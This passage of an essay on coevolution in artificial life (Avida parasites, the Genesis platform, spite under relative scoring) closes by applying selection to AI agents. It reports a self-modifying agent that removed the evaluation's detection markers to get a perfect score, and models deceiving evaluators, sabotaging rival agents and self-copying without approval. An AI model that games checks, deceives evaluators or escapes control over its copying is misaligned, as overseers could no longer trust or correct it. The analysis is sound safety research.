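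|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fitness (counting ones) | Designer | No opponents | Designer | Designer's selection rule | Designer's mutation rate |
| Hillis's sorting networks | Designer | Parasites evolve; designer pairs them with hosts by site | Designer counts inputs sorted | Designer deletes the worse half | Designer's mutation and mating rules |
| Competitive fitness sharing | Designer | Evolving opponents | Designer's formula, using numbers from the population | Designer's selection rule | Designer's mutation rate |
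| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, plus designers' extra rewards | Designers' formula, using win rates from the league | Designers' learning rule | Designers' schedule for adding frozen copies | Learning from games |
| Digital Red Queen | Core War, plus designers' survival score | Champions of earlier rounds | Designers split points among survivors | Designers keep the best program in each grid cell | A language model rewrites programs |
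| Avida with parasites | Designers' rules for food and infection | Evolving parasites | No score; programs gain or lose processing time | Programs copy themselves in a limited space | Copying errors at a rate the designers set |

In every system with opponents, the run itself supplies at least some of them. With fitness sharing, the population also determines how much each win is worth. The designer controls reproduction in every system except Avida, and AlphaStar barely uses reproduction.

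Variation could also depend more on the population. Bedau and Seymour let mutation rates adapt along with the agents. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention autoconstructive evolution, which Lee Spector introduced in 2001. In this method, individuals contain their own mechanisms of reproduction and variation, and these mechanisms evolve.

Counting the channels a designer controls does not show how much of the selection pressure the designer accounts for, because a single change to a payoff rule, such as awarding 3 points for a win with rock, can outweigh everything else. Measuring the population's contribution requires an experiment that changes the opponents and keeps the other channels fixed.

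### Parasites that respond to their hosts

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues ran such an experiment in Avida (*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, 2014). Host programs obtained the resource they needed by performing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. Their only logic instruction was NAND, which returns 0 only if both inputs are 1, so they had to build the other functions out of it. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the fewest NAND operations it requires. NOT needs one, and the hardest function, EQU, which returns 1 when its two inputs match, needs five.

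All nine functions gave access to the same resource, so performing a more complex one brought no extra benefit and could even slow a program's copying. A parasite could infect a host if the two had at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could therefore escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked.

Every run began with one host that could perform only NOT. The researchers added 400 parasites, also limited to NOT, to each population in half of the runs after 2,000 updates. An update is the time in which each host executes 30 instructions on average. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, or nearly 8,000 host generations at the ancestor's speed. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

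In an earlier Avida study, Lenski and colleagues saw EQU evolve in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, but they gave larger rewards for more complex functions. The comparison is loose because the two studies differed in other ways too, but it suggests that parasites can partly replace a reward scheme that a designer would otherwise have to write.

Hosts became slightly more complex even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this as a random walk that could not fall below the ancestor's complexity, because a less capable host could not reproduce. The much larger rise with parasites did not come from a simple arms race, because a complex function gives no general protection. A parasite that performs EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a parasite that performs NOT infects a NOT host.

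The parasites instead kept the ability to attack functions that earlier hosts had abandoned. Several kinds of host coexisted, so parasites that could infect many of them did well, and individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed just one. Going back to an abandoned function therefore did not help hosts, and the remaining options were mostly more complex.

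To test whether this depended on a whole population of parasites, the researchers also evolved hosts and parasites one mutant at a time. They picked a host that resisted the current parasite, then a parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Complexity rose no further than it did without parasites.

Two other treatments broke the feedback between the populations:

- With frozen parasites, the researchers saved the parasite population from the halfway point of a coevolving run. New hosts then evolved against that mix, because each newborn parasite received a random genotype from the saved list and not its parent's.
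- With replayed parasites, the list changed every 1,000 updates to match the history of the earlier run. The new hosts faced varied parasites that changed over time, but the changes no longer depended on what these hosts did.

The table gives rough probabilities converted from the rank statistics that Zaman and colleagues report. Each is the chance that a random run from one treatment ended with more complex hosts than a random run from another, counting ties as half.

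| Parasites that the hosts faced | Chance of beating a run without parasites | Chance of losing to a coevolving run |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolving | 92% | n/a |
| Frozen | 69% | 79% |
| Replayed | 61% | 76% |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | 68% | 78% |
| One mutant at a time | About 50% | 85% |

Frozen and replayed parasites both raised complexity, so a varied set of opponents helps even if it does not respond. Coevolving parasites raised complexity much further. The rules for food, infection, copying and mutation of hosts were the same in all three treatments, so the extra gain came from parasites evolving in response to the current hosts.

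Extinctions weaken the replay result. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 replayed runs, compared with 12 of the 50 coevolving runs. Extinct parasites exert no selection pressure, so some of the shortfall may come from their absence rather than their inability to respond. That inability probably contributed to the extinctions, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. Extinction is less of a problem for the frozen treatment, which fell short by about as much even though parasites died out in only 3 of its 49 runs.

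The setup had no built-in trend toward complexity. When Zaman and colleagues started hosts with EQU alone, complexity dropped quickly because simpler functions offered an easy escape from infection. It then levelled off at about the same height as in the runs started from NOT. EQU gave hosts a large benefit only when the parasites had caught up with the simpler functions.

Hosts that evolved with parasites also became more likely to switch functions after a single mutation, a trait that no rule specified. The researchers tested every possible single-instruction change in the most common host of each population. Changes that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in the coevolved hosts. When the researchers compared hosts that performed the same functions, these changes were less common in both groups, but the coevolved hosts still had significantly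 more of them. A host that can switch functions this way can escape its parasites in one step, and its descendants are more likely to survive.

The designers' choices still affected these results. Any shared function allowed infection, so extra functions exposed a host to more parasites, which explains why hosts stayed specialised. A different infection rule could have produced generalists. Under the rule the designers chose, the value of each function depended on the run, and how fast programs copied themselves determined which ones had descendants.

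### Removing the score

Dropping the fitness score altogether may not amount to natural selection, because the program can still favour some agents over others. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an open-source platform that has no such score. Each agent has a metabolic cost that rises with genome length to the power 1.5, so making a genome four times as long multiplies this cost by eight. Agents that break hard resource limits die. The program then compares the rest on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions, and favours agents that no other agent dominates on the three together.

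Sharma ran 12 populations of 512 agents for 10,000 generations while phasing out external fitness. Seven sustained evolutionary activity, meaning that at least a tenth of genome edits typically lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 30% to 80%. The platform still did significantly better than four baselines, including random search and MAP-Elites. In all seven successful runs, however, the complexity of the agents' behaviour stopped rising at about the same level.

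The designer also has a large part in Genesis. One component adjusts the strength of the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. Another stores unusual genotypes, cuts back dominant lineages and reintroduces stored genotypes when novelty runs low. Without either one, the failure rate rose from about 42% to over 90%. The three comparison axes are also criteria, even though no formula adds them into a single score.

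Using a numerical score is different from applying a designer's criterion. Hillis's networks had a numerical score, but the parasites changed which network ranked higher. Genesis has no single score, but an agent that uses less energy is better on that measure whatever other agents are present.

A second experiment tested whether letting agents alter their surroundings would raise the limit on complexity. Agents could release a lasting chemical around them. In a control condition, they incurred the penalty for releasing it but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the complexity of the agents' actions was the same in both conditions, because they had not evolved to respond to the chemical. Sharma concludes that agents that modify their environment will not produce open-ended growth without frequency-dependent selection. Avida's parasites provide that kind of selection,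 but Avida and Genesis differ too much for Avida's results to show that parasites would have raised the limit in Genesis.

### Spite

Relative scoring can also favour a trait that lowers its carrier's own payoff. The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1988 that an agent in a finite population can gain a relative advantage this way if it lowers its rivals' payoffs more. Biologists call such behaviour spite.

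Suppose N agents compete for offspring, and one of them can pay 1 point to take 3 points from a rival. Its standing, meaning its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, changes by

−1 + 3/(N − 1)

The 3 points are divided by N − 1 because one rival's loss is averaged over all N − 1 of the actor's rivals.

| Agents competing | Actor's own payoff | Average payoff of the others | Actor's standing |
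|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

With two or three agents, the spiteful act increases the actor's share of offspring under any rule that gives offspring in proportion to payoff, although everyone involved loses points. With four agents it leaves that share unchanged, and with more than four the actor loses more points than the average rival does. A designer who looked only at relative scores in a population of two would see the spiteful agent doing well.

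Some selection rules favor the spiteful act over a wider range of population sizes. If an algorithm lets agents play in pairs and copies the member of each pair with the higher payoff, every comparison involves two agents, so selection favors the act in a population of any size. Suppose instead that the algorithm deletes the worst of ten agents and replaces it with a copy of a random survivor. If all ten would otherwise have had the same payoff, the act leaves the victim with the lowest. The spiteful agent is then safe from deletion and has a one in nine chance of being copied. Without the act, it would have had the same chance of deletion as the others.

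Spite requires a victim that competes with the attacker for places in the next generation. A sorting network in Hillis's experiment could not lower another network's score directly, and lowering a parasite's score would not have helped it against other networks. In Digital Red Queen, candidate warriors compete for a cell of the grid without meeting, so they can attack only frozen champions. These attacks are not spite, because the designers' scoring formula rewards killing the champions. Spite also gives no advantage under fixed fitness, where no agent can change another's score.

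This calculation about incentives shows that a scoring rule can reward sabotage even if its designer never mentions it. It does not predict that a run will find spite, because mutation must first produce an agent able to harm a rival, and the encounter rules must allow the harm.

### Selection among AI agents

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. He claims more broadly that selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, so it can spread traits nobody chose. The coevolution results support part of that claim. The one-step escapes of the Avida hosts spread although no rule rewarded them, and spite can spread against the interests of everyone in the population.

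They do not show that such traits will usually be harmful. The Avida hosts evolved more complex functions, and Pollack and Blair's self-play produced a better backgammon player. What spreads depends on the payoffs and on who competes with whom, so an argument that selection will favor deception or power-seeking in AI agents has to be based on the particular incentives they face.

Harris (2026) models some of those incentives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AI programs design their successors, and humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get. Fitness need not rise over time, because a program can design worse successors. Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy, whose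 descendants are all copies of it too.

Suppose human evaluators reward real capability with up to 10 units of fitness, but programs can gain up to 3 more by deceiving them. If capability and deception evolve independently and their contributions add up, the maximum fitness is 13, and a population can approach it only by maximising both. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on bounded fitness from objective tasks instead of human judgment. He accepts that programs may still find ways to exploit an automated test, but expects less selection for deceiving people.

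Deception spreads in this model without frequency dependence, since rivals can't change a program's fitness. A flawed fixed criterion alone can thus produce traits that nobody wants. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code and an evaluation decides which changes to keep. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use. That case comes from a real AI system, whereas the evidence for traits that spread through relative scoring comes from games, simulations and arithmetic.

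Objective tests would not remove the incentive for spite. Suppose two AI agents take a test that a program marks from 0 to 100, and the agent with the higher mark gets the next allocation of computing power. If one agent can give up 1 point to lower the other's mark by 3, it gains 2 points relative to the other. Harris's model leaves out strategic interaction between lineages, so its results do not cover this case. Testing the agents separately would help, because neither could then affect the other's mark. A fixed pass mark would also help, provided the agents that pass do not have to share a fixed amount of computing power.

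Selection on real outcomes can also correct a mistaken test. In Lo and Zhao's model, the environment takes one of two states in each generation, and only individuals whose action suits that state reproduce. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 60% of its members choose the action that suits it. Suppose the evaluator wrongly sets the target at 55%. With the model's baseline settings, an agent that searches for improvements cuts its measured error a hundredfold about every six generations as it approaches the wrong target. A lineage already at 60% slowly outgrows it, but each hundredfold cut in the population's true loss takes about 450 generations. The correction also requires such a lineage to exist already.

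Reproduction is the weakest point in extending these results to AI agents. Harris notes that people still decide which AI systems get computing power, so reproduction remains under human control, as it was in Hillis's experiment. Competition can make a trait valuable without the developer's knowledge, but a developer who notices the trait can refuse to copy the system that has it, whatever its score. No one oversaw the hosts in Avida in this way. An AI system would be in their position only if it could obtain computing power and run copies of itself without anyone's approval.
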